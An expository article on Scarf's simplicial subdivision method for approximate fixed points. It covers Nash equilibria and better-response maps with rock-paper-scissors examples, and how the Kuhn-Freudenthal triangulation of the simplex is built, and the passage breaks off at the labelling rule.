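# Scarf's simplicial subdivision method for computing fixed points and Nash equilibria

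## Mixed strategies, Nash equilibrium and fixed points

Scarf's simplicial subdivision method is an algorithm for finding approximate fixed points, points that a continuous function barely moves. The economist Herbert Scarf devised it in the 1960s to compute the prices at which supply meets demand across a whole economy. Game theorists can also use it, because a game's Nash equilibria are the fixed points of a suitably chosen function. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2026), methods of this family are still widely used in low dimensions.

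### Mixed strategies and regret

A finite game has a fixed number of players, each with a finite list of actions. When every player has chosen an action, each receives a numerical payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. Rock (action 1) beats scissors, paper (action 2) beats rock, and scissors (action 3) beats paper. The winner gets 1, the loser gets -1, and a draw gives both players 0.

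| Own action | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, rock | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| 2, paper | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| 3, scissors | -1 | 1 | 0 |

A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock will soon lose to paper, so it is better to randomize. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's n actions, so it is a list of n nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is a simplex. Its dimension is n-1, because the last probability follows from the others. With two actions the simplex is a line segment, with three it is a triangle, and with four it is a tetrahedron. Each corner represents always playing one action, and the centre of the rock-paper-scissors triangle is the mixed strategy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A strategy profile consists of one mixed strategy for each player.

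To judge a mixed strategy, a player needs to know what each action would earn. *Deviation payoff* is the name for this quantity in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023): the expected payoff of one action when the other players keep to their mixed strategies. Against an opponent who plays x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), the table gives

- rock: u₁ = x₃ - x₂
- paper: u₂ = x₁ - x₃
- scissors: u₃ = x₂ - x₁

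If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 1/4 and scissors -1/4.

A player's regret is the largest deviation payoff minus the payoff from the player's current mixed strategy. Suppose both players use (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each earns 0 on average, since they play identically and one player's win is the other's loss. A player who switched to paper would earn 1/4, so each player's regret is 1/4. Regret cannot be negative because the current payoff is a weighted average of the deviation payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. For the same reason, no other mixed strategy can beat the best single action, so only switches to single actions need to be checked.

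A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's regret is 0. John Nash introduced the concept and, in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), gave an equivalent test that is often easier to apply. Each player must put positive probability only on actions that are best against the other players' strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose each action with probability one third, every deviation has payoff 0, so every action is a best action and the profile passes the test.

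It is also the only equilibrium of the game. Either player can secure an average of 0 by playing each move with probability one third, and the two payoffs always sum to 0, so both players must earn exactly 0 in any equilibrium. Therefore no deviation payoff against either player's equilibrium strategy x can be positive. The three deviation payoffs, x₃ - x₂, x₁ - x₃ and x₂ - x₁, sum to 0, so they must all be 0, which means x₁ = x₂ = x₃.

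At a Nash equilibrium, *every* player's regret must be zero. If Ann plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each and Bob always plays rock, Bob has no regret, because no strategy earns him more than 0 against Ann. Ann's regret is 1, since paper would win every round.

Algorithms usually compute an ε-equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player's regret exceeds ε, rather than an exact equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players use (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the best deviation is paper, which earns 0.01, so this is a 0.01-equilibrium. The value of ε means little without the scale of the payoffs. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses payoffs between 0 and 1, a common convention. Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from -1 to 1, twice that range, so a regret of 0.01 corresponds to 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale.

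Rock-paper-scissors is also symmetric, meaning that the players have the same actions and the same payoff table. When both use the same mixed strategy, they have the same regret, so one point of the triangle describes the profile and one number measures how far it falls short of equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries. For a symmetric game, we therefore only need to search one simplex for a mixed strategy that all the players can share. Games whose players differ need one simplex per player.

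### Fixed points and Brouwer's theorem

A map f from the simplex to itself takes each point x to a point f(x) in the same simplex. It is continuous if, at every x, we can keep f(y) as close to f(x) as we like by taking y close enough to x. A fixed point of f is a point x with f(x) = x.

L.E.J. Brouwer proved around 1910 that every continuous map from a nonempty, convex, compact set in n-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point. A simplex is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary.

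In one dimension, every continuous map f from the interval [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. The graph of f lies in the unit square, and its fixed points are where it meets the diagonal on which output equals input. Since f(0) is at least 0, the graph starts on or above this diagonal, and since f(1) is at most 1, it ends on or below it. Because f is continuous, the graph must meet the diagonal at some point, where f(t) = t. A discontinuous map may have no fixed point. For example, the map that sends every t up to 1/2 to 1, and every larger t to 0, jumps over the diagonal without meeting it.

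Convexity matters too. Rotating the triangle by a third of a full turn, which sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₃, x₁, x₂), fixes only the centre. On the triangle's three edges alone, which do not form a convex set, the same rotation has no fixed point.

A proof that a fixed point exists need not show how to find it. A common textbook proof of Brouwer's theorem works by contradiction. Suppose f moves every point. Then each x could be sent to the point where the ray from f(x) through x reaches the boundary. This would move the whole simplex continuously onto its boundary while leaving each boundary point in place, like pulling a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. That is known to be impossible, so f must have a fixed point, but the argument doesn't help locate it. *Variable Dimension Fixed Point Algorithms and Triangulations* (Talman, 1980) points out that Brouwer's own proof was not constructive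 either.

An obvious way to look for a fixed point is to apply f repeatedly and see whether the points converge. If f is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1, they converge to the unique fixed point. Other maps can cycle instead. The turning map sends the rock corner (1, 0, 0) to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, forever. A player who always picks the best reply to the previous action makes the same moves, because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. The equilibrium is at the centre of this cycle, so the points never get any closer to it.

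On an interval, a better method is to record only the direction in which f moves each grid point and look for two neighbours that move in opposite directions. For example, f(t) = cos t, with t in radians, maps [0,1] into itself. On a grid of tenths, f(0.7) is about 0.765, so f moves 0.7 to the right, and f(0.8) is about 0.697, so f moves 0.8 to the left. By the argument about the diagonal, f has a fixed point between 0.7 and 0.8 (it is near 0.739), and a finer grid would locate it more precisely.

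In a triangle, points can move in any direction, not just left or right, and a curve through the triangle can miss a fixed point. To handle this, Scarf's method replaces the two directions with n labels and the pair of neighbours with a small simplex.

Such a search returns an approximate fixed point, meaning a point x for which f(x) lies within a stated distance η of x. An approximation is reasonable to accept because a computer can evaluate f at only finitely many points, and those values do not determine a continuous map between them. Exact answers can also be irrational. Nash analyzed a simplified poker game for three players and found a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 - √321)/10, or about 0.308. This probability is irrational even though the rules involve only whole numbers of chips and equal splits of the pot. Chen, Deng and Teng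 (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, give this as the reason why a standard model of computation has to allow some inaccuracy when a game has three or more players.

An approximate fixed point need not be near a true one. The map f(t) = t + 0.001(1 - t) on [0,1] has its only fixed point at t = 1, but it moves the point 0 by just 0.001. With η = 0.001, the point 0 is therefore an approximate fixed point, even though its distance from the true one is 1.

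### From existence proofs to an algorithm

Nash first proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), a note of about one page. He mapped each strategy profile to the set of all profiles made up of best replies to it, and looked for a profile that belongs to its own set. To show that one exists, he used a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which extends Brouwer's to maps whose values are sets. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to best replies because they can change abruptly and needn't be unique. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is paper, the best reply to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) is scissors, and every mixed strategy is a best reply to playing each with probability one third.

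In the 1951 paper, Nash replaced the best replies with a continuous map that only shifts some probability toward better actions, and applied Brouwer's theorem directly. He called this a considerable improvement on the earlier proof. The map is also more convenient for computation, because its value is a single point that a program can compute.

Neither proof gave a procedure for finding the equilibrium. In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm for two-player games that follows a path to an exact equilibrium in finitely many steps. Scarf extended the path-following idea to any continuous map on the simplex. He circulated *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping* (1966) as a Yale discussion paper, and it appeared in a journal in 1967.

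Scarf had economies in mind rather than games. In 1874 Léon Walras described an economy in which every price affects the supply and demand of every good, and in 1954 Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved, under suitable assumptions, that such an economy has prices at which all markets clear. Scarf's former students Shoven and Whalley recall in *Herbert Scarf (1930-2015)* that these proofs gave no direct way to calculate those prices. Walras had suggested a natural process in which the price of a good rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. But Scarf constructed economies in which this process makes prices spiral forever, the same problem as with the turning triangle. Van der Laan and Talman (1987) cite this result in *Computing Economic Equilibria by Variable Dimension Algorithms* as part of the case for algorithms like his.

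A list of n prices can be represented as a point of the same simplex as a mixed strategy over n actions. In Walras's model only relative prices matter, so an economist can scale them to sum to 1, as probabilities do. Scarf wanted to use the computed prices to evaluate economic policy. Shoven and Whalley then used his algorithm to study taxation, and the US Treasury later built a model of the American economy using a similar approach.

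Scarf's original algorithm moved through collections of grid points that he called primitive sets. In 1968 Harold Kuhn restated the approach in terms of triangulations, which divide the simplex into small simplices that meet face to face. Talman reports that almost all the later algorithms use triangulations, and the method now usually appears in that form.

The method first divides the simplex into small cells whose corners have coordinates that are fractions with a common denominator D. At each corner it visits, it evaluates f and labels the corner with the number of a coordinate that f reduces there. Starting from the boundary of the simplex, it moves from cell to neighbouring cell, always crossing a face whose corners carry exactly the labels 1 to n-1, until it reaches a cell whose n corners carry all n labels. Each coordinate therefore decreases at some corner of that cell. Because the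 corners are close together and the coordinates always sum to 1, f barely moves any point in the cell, so every point in it is an approximate fixed point.

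## Better-response maps whose fixed points are equilibria

To use Scarf's method on a game, we need a continuous map whose fixed points are the game's equilibria and whose values a program can compute from the deviation payoffs.

### Why best replies will not do

The natural candidate maps each strategy profile to the one in which every player uses their most profitable strategy against the others' current strategies. The lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) use this function to motivate Nash's theorem. At a fixed point, no player has a better strategy to switch to, so the profile is an equilibrium.

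Best replies can jump and needn't be unique, and a rule for breaking ties doesn't remove the jumps. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose we break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered action. The best-reply function then sends every point in the triangle of mixed strategies to a corner. No corner is its own best reply, so the function has no fixed point, although the game has an equilibrium.

Adding a special rule that sends the centre to itself would create a fixed point, but we couldn't detect it from nearby points. Those points would still map to a corner about 0.82 away, so none of them would be an approximate fixed point for any small η.

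Nash's 1951 map avoids the jump by moving probability toward an action in proportion to its advantage, so the move shrinks to zero as the advantage does.

### Nash's map

In a symmetric game where all players use the same mixed strategy x, the map takes the form that *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* uses. Let u_a(x) be the deviation payoff of action a, and let ū(x) be the average payoff, x₁u₁(x) + … + x_n u_n(x), which is what a player earns by using x. The gain of action a is the amount by which it beats the average, or 0 if it doesn't:

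g_a(x) = max(0, u_a(x) - ū(x))

Let G(x) be the sum of all n gains. The better-response map B is

B_a(x) = (x_a + g_a(x)) / (1 + G(x))

We add each action's gain to its probability, then divide by the new total, 1 + G, so that the probabilities sum to 1. No entry is negative, so B(x) is a mixed strategy. B is continuous because the gains vary continuously with x and 1 + G is never below 1.

When both rock-paper-scissors players use the same strategy, the average payoff is 0, and an action's gain is simply its deviation payoff if that is positive. At (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), rock earns 0, paper 0.1 and scissors -0.1. Only paper has a gain, so

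B(0.4, 0.3, 0.3) = (0.4, 0.4, 0.3)/1.1 ≈ (0.364, 0.364, 0.273)

Rock loses probability here even though it earns the average, because the division shrinks every entry. In general, an action's probability rises only if its gain is larger than x_a G, so an action that beats the average can still lose probability if its probability is already high. At (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), paper's gain is 0.2 and scissors' gain is 0.3, so G is 0.5, and paper's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533.

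The new strategy as a whole is nevertheless a better response, in the sense that it earns more than x against opponents who keep to x. Its payoff against them is (ū + Σ g_a u_a)/(1 + G). Subtracting ū gives

improvement = Σ g_a (u_a - ū)/(1 + G) = Σ g_a²/(1 + G)

The last step works because g_a equals u_a - ū whenever it isn't zero. In the example the improvement is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009.

The formula stays the same with more players, but the deviation payoffs take more work to compute. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* gives an example with three players, who each pick 1, 2 or 3. A player who alone picks a number a receives a. If exactly two players pick a, each of them receives -a, and if all three pick the same number, they all receive 0. When everyone plays (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the deviation payoffs are 0.63, -0.5 and -0.36, and the average payoff is -0.331. Only action 1 has a payoff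 above the average, with a gain of 0.961, so B moves the strategy to about (0.541, 0.255, 0.204).

If the players differ, or use different strategies, each needs a map of their own. For player i, with deviation payoffs u_ia, average payoff ū_i and gains g_ia = max(0, u_ia - ū_i) that sum to G_i, it is

B_ia(x) = (x_ia + g_ia(x)) / (1 + G_i(x))

The variable x is the whole profile, because each player's gains depend on what the others do. The combined map applies all the individual maps at once, and a profile is a fixed point only if no player's strategy moves. Suppose Ann plays each of rock, paper and scissors with probability one third and Bob always plays rock. Bob can't gain by switching, so he stays at rock. For Ann, paper has a gain of 1, so she moves to (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Bob then moves at the next step, because rock now earns him -1/2, which is also his average, while paper earns 0 and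 scissors 1/2. His gains are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1, and his new strategy is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

If all players in a symmetric game use the same strategy, B maps them all to the same new strategy. We can therefore apply Brouwer's theorem to B on a single simplex, which gives an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy.

Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change B, because gains are differences. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number h multiplies every gain by h. Hofbauer, in *Game Dynamics*, writes this factor into the map as a step size:

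B_a(x) = (x_a + h g_a(x)) / (1 + h G(x))

The fixed points are the same for every h, but a larger h moves the other points further. Hofbauer also notes that the map isn't smooth. It has kinks where an action's gain reaches zero, but it is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, any two points a distance d apart have images at most Ld apart.

### Why the fixed points are exactly the equilibria

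Every equilibrium is a fixed point of B. At an equilibrium x, regret is 0, so no action earns more than the average. Every gain is then 0, so G is 0 and B(x) = x.

For the other direction, suppose B(x) = x. The average payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions in use, meaning those with positive probability. They can't all beat their own average, so at least one of them, say action c, earns no more than ū. Its gain is 0, and the formula gives

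x_c = B_c(x) = x_c / (1 + G)

Since x_c is positive, dividing by it leaves 1 + G = 1, so G = 0. Gains are never negative, so they are all 0. No action beats the average, so regret is 0 and x is an equilibrium. With one map per player, the same argument applies to each player separately.

The improvement formula gives a second proof. If B(x) = x, the improvement is 0, so the sum of the squared gains is 0 and every gain is 0.

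Nash's map *adds* gains to probabilities, so it can raise the probability of an action that currently has probability 0. The better-known replicator dynamics multiplies each action's probability by its payoff, after shifting the payoffs to make them positive, and then rescales, so an action with probability 0 stays at 0 however well it would do. Berger and Hofbauer (2004) point out in *Irrational Behavior in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash Dynamics* that every profile in which each player uses a single action is therefore stationary. Both players always choosing rock would be a fixed point, although either could win every round with paper. A fixed-point algorithm that used the replicator rule could stop at such a corner. Under Nash's map, paper has a gain of 1 there, and the rock corner moves to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

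### Geanakoplos's map

Nash's map compares a finite list of actions, which is enough in a finite game because a player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities. In other games, a player may choose from a continuum, such as the possible quantities to produce, or have a nonlinear payoff.

In *Nash and Walras equilibrium via Brouwer*, Geanakoplos (2003) found a continuous map for many such games by changing what the player maximizes. He recalls first thinking about using Brouwer's theorem without Kakutani's extension in 1974, as an undergraduate in Scarf's lectures on mathematical economics. He continued to think about the problem until a celebration of Scarf's 65th birthday in 1995.

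His map charges players for moving away from their current strategy. In the form that Haake and Su (2006), in *A Simplicial Algorithm Approach to Nash Equilibria in Concave Games*, give, player i moves from x_i to

φ_i(x) = the strategy y that maximizes u_i(y, x₋ᵢ) - ‖y - x_i‖²

Here x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and ‖y - x_i‖ is the distance between y and x_i.

The map requires payoffs that are continuous, and concave in the player's own strategy. A payoff is concave if its value at a weighted average of two strategies is always at least the same weighted average of its values at those strategies. Subtracting the squared distance makes the objective strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximizer. When a continuous function on a compact set has a unique maximizer, that maximizer varies continuously with the function, so φ is continuous.

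The fixed points of φ are again the equilibria. If x_i is a best reply, it maximizes the payoff and has zero penalty, so φ_i leaves it unchanged. If it isn't, some strategy y has a payoff higher by D > 0. By concavity, moving a fraction t of the way toward y raises the payoff by at least tD, while the penalty is only t²‖y - x_i‖². For small enough t the gain exceeds the penalty, so φ_i moves x_i.

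In a finite game, if u is the list of deviation payoffs, completing the square shows that φ(x) is the point of the simplex nearest to x + u/2. (Haake and Su's formula for two-player games leaves out the x, which doesn't agree with their general definition.) A program can find the nearest point by subtracting the same number from every coordinate of x + u/2 and replacing any negative result with 0. The number must make the resulting coordinates add up to 1, and the program can find it by sorting the original coordinates.

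At (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in rock-paper-scissors, x + u/2 is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), which is already in the simplex. At (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), x + u/2 is (0.8, 0.45, -0.25), and the nearest point of the simplex is (0.675, 0.325, 0). Geanakoplos's map can therefore reduce an action's probability to zero in one step, while Nash's map never does, because it divides a positive probability by a finite number.

Haake and Su also apply the map to two firms that sell the same good. Choosing round numbers for their example, let the price be 30 minus the total output, and let each unit cost the first firm 9 and the second firm 3. In equilibrium they produce 5 and 11 units. If the second firm produces q₂, the first firm's best reply is (21 - q₂)/2. With distance measured in units of output, maximizing profit minus squared distance gives

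(21 - q₂ + 2q₁)/4

This is halfway between the current output q₁ and the best reply. If both firms start at 0, their best replies are 10.5 and 13.5, and the map moves them to 5.25 and 6.75.

### Becker and Chakrabarti's map

*Satisficing behavior, Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem and Nash Equilibrium* (Becker and Chakrabarti, 2005) requires only quasi-concave payoffs. A payoff is quasi-concave if, for every level, the strategies that earn more than that level form a convex set. When the strategy is a single number, the payoff can rise to a peak and then fall, with slopes of any shape, but it cannot have a second separate peak.

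Their map extends Nash's idea from a list of actions to all of a player's strategies. The gain of a strategy a for player i is

g_i(x, a) = max(0, u_i(a, x₋ᵢ) - u_i(x))

and the map is

b_i(x) = (x_i + ∫ g_i(x, a) a da) / (1 + ∫ g_i(x, a) da)

Both integrals run over all of the player's strategies. The result is a weighted average of the current strategy, which has weight 1, and every better strategy, which is weighted by its gain. Replacing the integrals with sums over the n actions of a finite game gives Nash's map.

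To see that a fixed point is an equilibrium, suppose b_i(x) = x_i but the total gain, ∫ g_i(x, a) da, is positive. Rearranging the formula shows that x_i is a weighted average of strategies that are all strictly better than x_i. By quasi-concavity these strategies form a convex set, which contains any weighted average of its points. So x_i would be strictly better than itself, which is impossible. The total gain must therefore be 0, and because the payoff is continuous, no strategy has a positive gain. Conversely, at an equilibrium all gains are 0 and the map leaves x_i in place.

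A one-player example shows what goes wrong with Geanakoplos's map when payoffs are not concave. The player chooses s between 0 and 1 and earns s², so the best choice is 1. The payoff only rises, so it is quasi-concave, but it isn't concave. From a current choice x, Geanakoplos's map maximizes

s² - (s - x)² = 2xs - x²

For every positive x, the expression is largest at s = 1, so the map's only value is 1. At x = 0 the expression is 0 for every s, so all choices tie, including 0 itself, and the map is many-valued. Becker and Chakrabarti's map is continuous. It sends 0 to (1/4)/(4/3) = 0.1875, and its only fixed point is 1.

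Profits in the two-firm example also stop being concave if total output can exceed 30. Beyond that point the price stays at 0 and each further unit reduces profit only by its production cost, so profit falls less steeply than before. Profit still has a single peak, so the integral map applies.

### Choosing among the maps

| Map | Payoff in the player's own strategy | Work for one player at one point |
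|---|---|---|
| Nash | linear, with a finite list of actions | n deviation payoffs and some arithmetic |
| Geanakoplos | concave | the same payoffs and a sort in a finite game; otherwise a maximization |
| Becker and Chakrabarti | quasi-concave | two integrals over the player's strategy set |

Scarf's method must compute these integrals at every grid point where it evaluates the map. This takes little computation when a strategy is a single number, such as a quantity. For a mixed strategy over five actions, the integrals run over a four-dimensional region, so taking ten sample values in each dimension would require 10,000 sample points per evaluation. Closed formulas can avoid the sampling in some games, but in a finite game Nash's map gives the same fixed points with only five deviation payoffs.

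Geanakoplos's map is easier to justify when payoffs are concave but not linear. A computer can solve a concave maximization reliably because every local maximum is also a global one. Haake and Su base their algorithm for games with several players on this map, and note that they could use Becker and Chakrabarti's instead.

### Repeating the map

Applying a better-response map over and over, which *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* calls iterated better-response, fails in rock-paper-scissors. Starting from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), Nash's map gives the following strategies, with their distance from the equilibrium at the centre:

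| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.074 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.118 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.117 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.102 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.157 | 0.111 |

The distance nearly doubles in five steps, although it doesn't grow at every step. Each new strategy would do better against an opponent who kept playing the old one, but the opponent makes the same change simultaneously. Once both have shifted toward paper, scissors is the best response.

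Whole numbers show where this leads. The strategies in the table are proportional to (4, 3, 3), (4, 4, 3), (4, 5, 3), (4, 6, 4), (4, 6, 6) and (4, 6, 8). At each step, the map adds any positive deviation payoff, which is just a difference between two of the numbers. Starting from a strategy proportional to (m, m + d, m - d), three steps give

(m, m + 2d, m) → (m, m + 2d, m + 2d) → (m, m + 2d, m + 4d)

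The last strategy has the same form as the first, with the actions rotated, m replaced by m + 2d, and d replaced by 2d. The ratio r = d/m therefore becomes 2r/(1 + 2r). When r is small, the new ratio is almost twice the old one, so starting closer to the equilibrium only delays moving away from it. The ratio is 1/4 at step 2 and 1/3 at step 5, then 2/5, 4/9 and so on, approaching 1/2.

The strategies therefore approach a cycle of nine points, which are (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), (1/5, 2/5, 2/5) and their rotations. Regret is at least 1/6 at every point on the cycle, which is higher than at the starting point.

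Iterating Geanakoplos's map doesn't work better here, because each step multiplies the distance from the centre by √7/2, or about 1.32, as long as x + u/2 stays in the simplex.

Smaller steps reduce the error without always removing it. Hofbauer reports results for matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. For a small step size h, repeating Nash's map leads to a closed curve around the equilibrium, and the iterates keep circling. With payoffs of 1 and -1, the radius of the curve is about 0.29h, so halving the step halves the remaining error.

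In the limit of infinitely small steps, the map becomes a differential equation in which x_a changes at the rate g_a - x_a G. George Brown and John von Neumann proposed this equation in 1950 as a way to compute optimal strategies in symmetric two-player zero-sum games. In those games, which include rock-paper-scissors, its solutions do converge to the set of equilibria.

It need not converge in other games. Berger and Hofbauer change the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors to 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -3 for a loss. The equilibrium is still at the centre, but solutions that start near it spiral outward toward a cycle. They then add a fourth action that always earns slightly less than paper, but it stays in use along most solutions. This happens because the equation pulls the probabilities of two equally good actions together as long as play keeps moving, and a small enough disadvantage barely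 changes this. In their simulations, the inferior action's probability reached zero on the cycle only once its disadvantage was about 0.47.

Moving a small fraction of the way toward a best reply has a similar problem. *Discretized best-response dynamics for the rock-paper-scissors game* (Hofbauer and Bednarik, 2017) shows that the equilibrium attracts in continuous time but repels when the steps have positive size, so the iterates end up in a ring around it. According to Hofbauer, the ring's outer edge shrinks only roughly in proportion to the square root of the step size, so making the step a hundred times smaller brings the edge about ten times closer to the equilibrium.

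*Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* reports that, in practice, iterated better-response tends to struggle to converge to mixed-strategy equilibria. So does fictitious play, in which players best-respond to the record of past actions. Users can run these methods from many starting points and keep only the results with low regret, but this does not guarantee that they will find an equilibrium.

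### Two-by-two games

The behaviour of Nash's map falls into three classes for games with two players and two actions each. Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007) announced this classification in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*. In *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, Kitchens, Becker and colleagues (2008) describe the classes as trivial, elliptic and hyperbolic.

The trivial class contains games with a dominant action, one that is better for a player whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other. Repeating the map then works, but it can be slow. Suppose the dominant action always earns 1 more than the other action, and let z be the probability of the inferior action. The gain of the dominant action is z, so the map changes z to z/(1 + z). If z starts at 1, it becomes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and is still 1/100 after 99 steps.

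Matching pennies belongs to the elliptic class, where play circles the equilibrium. With payoffs of 1 and -1 and the ordinary map (h = 1), Hofbauer reports convergence to a cycle of eight profiles. Suppose Ann wins when the coins match, and write each profile as her probability of heads followed by Bob's. One such cycle is

(1/2, 3/4) → (2/3, 3/4) → (3/4, 1/2) → (3/4, 1/3) → (1/2, 1/4) → (1/3, 1/4) → (1/4, 1/2) → (1/4, 2/3)

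and then back to (1/2, 3/4).

The third class, hyperbolic, contains chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. It has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves and one in which both randomize. A simpler game with the same pattern pays both players 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Near the mixed equilibrium, where both play each action with probability 1/2, an error shrinks or grows depending on its direction. If both players choose action 1 with probability 0.51, the error roughly halves at the next step. If one uses 0.51 and the other 0.49, the error grows by about half, and play moves toward one of the other two equilibria.

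Even in the direction where errors shrink, they do so only if the payoffs are small enough. Suppose the reward for choosing differently is 4.5 instead of 1, and both players choose action 1 with probability 1/3. Action 1 then earns 3 against an average payoff of 2, so the map moves both players to (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. By symmetry, the next step takes them back to 1/3, and they alternate forever. Hofbauer notes the same two-step cycle for large step sizes in the hawk-dove game, biologists' version of chicken.

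Scarf's method avoids these cycles because it uses B only to label grid points and never follows the map from point to point.

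## Dividing the simplex and labelling the grid points

Scarf's method evaluates the map at finitely many points, so it begins by choosing those points and joining them into cells.

### The grid

A triangulation divides a simplex into smaller simplices, and any two that touch must share a whole face. A face is the part of a simplex spanned by some of its corners, such as a side of a triangle. In a triangulated triangle, this means that no corner of a small triangle can lie partway along a neighbour's side. Each interior side therefore belongs to exactly two small triangles and each boundary side to exactly one, so crossing an interior side always leads to exactly one neighbour.

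The standard textbook triangulation is barycentric subdivision, which adds the centre of every face and cuts a triangle into six. Repeating it makes the cells as small as we like, but their number grows quickly. For a triangle, each round guarantees only that the largest diameter shrinks to 2/3 of what it was, according to Tinarrage (2026), in *Sharp approximate Carathéodory theorem and application to iterated Delaunay refinement*. We therefore need four rounds to be sure of reducing the diameter to a quarter, which produces 6⁴ = 1,296 triangles, while a regular grid needs only 16.

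The points of the regular grid are the lists of fractions with denominator D. We write each one as a list k of n nonnegative whole numbers that sum to D, so for D = 4 the list (2, 1, 1) stands for the mixed strategy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). To form the cells, we use n-1 fixed moves, where move i shifts one unit from coordinate i to coordinate i+1. We start from a base point and make every move once, in any order. The n points we visit, including the base point, are the corners of a cell, provided no coordinate ever becomes negative.

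With three actions there are two moves, and the base point (2, 1, 1) gives two cells:

- move 1, then move 2: (2, 1, 1) → (1, 2, 1) → (1, 1, 2)
- move 2, then move 1: (2, 1, 1) → (2, 0, 2) → (1, 1, 2)

These cells share the side from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 2). The base point (4, 0, 0) gives only one cell, because move 2 subtracts from coordinate 2 and so cannot come first when that coordinate is 0.

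This is the Kuhn or Freudenthal triangulation. According to Ivanov's *Scarf's theorems, simplices, and oriented matroids* (2022), Hans Freudenthal considered only D = 2, and Kuhn and Scarf extended it to every D. Kuhn remarked in *Some Combinatorial Lemmas in Topology* (1960) that a simplex is somewhat complicated to divide, while a cube is trivial to divide. Cubes also explain why the cells of this grid fit together.

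We can describe each grid point by the sums y_i = k_{i+1} + … + k_n for i = 1, …, n-1. In these coordinates, move i adds 1 to y_i. The base point becomes the lowest corner of a unit cube, and making the moves in some order traces a path along the cube's edges to the opposite corner. Each order gives one simplex, and together these simplices fill the cube. A square splits into two triangles, and a three-dimensional cube splits into six tetrahedra, which Fraigniaud, Nguyen and Paz (2025) draw in *A Simple Lower Bound for Set Agreement in Dynamic Networks*. The whole simplex is the region D ≥ y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ y_{n-1} ≥ 0, and its boundary runs along faces of the small simplices without cutting through any of them.

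The region has 1/(n-1)! of the volume of a cube with side D, and each cell has 1/(n-1)! of the volume of a cube with side 1, so there are D^(n-1) cells. Jojić and Papaz (2024), in *Shelling of links and star clusters in edgewise subdivision of a simplex*, reach the same number without comparing volumes. They give each cell a code of n-1 digits, each between 0 and D-1, and show that every possible code belongs to exactly one cell. The digits are the coordinates y of the base point, and their arrangement records the order of the moves. For example, the base point (2, 1, 1) has y = (2, 1), and its two cells get the codes 21 and 12.

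Each grid point corresponds to one way of placing n-1 dividers in a row of D units. The dividers split the units into n groups, some possibly empty, whose sizes are the point's coordinates. The units and dividers together fill D+n-1 positions, and n-1 of these hold dividers, so there are C(D+n-1, n-1) grid points. For n = 3 and D = 4, there are C(6, 2) = 15 grid points and 16 cells.

These numbers grow quickly with n. With five actions and D = 100, there are 100 million cells and about 4.6 million points. A program never has to store them, because it can reconstruct any cell from a base point and an order of moves. The implementation in gameanalysis, a Python package, keeps only these two lists and the labels of the current cell's corners.

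The cells of the triangle are all equilateral, with sides of length √2/D. With four or more actions, some edges are longer. For example, when D = 2, cutting the four corners off a tetrahedron at the midpoints of its edges leaves an octahedron, which the grid divides into four tetrahedra around one of its diagonals. This diagonal is √2 times as long as the octahedron's edges. In general, the mesh of the regular grid is √(2⌊n/2⌋)/D once D is at least ⌊n/2⌋, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For a fixed number of actions, doubling D therefore halves the mesh.

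### The labelling rule

Let f be the map whose fixed points we want. Each grid point x gets the label

ℓ(x) = the smallest i for which f_i(x) < x_i

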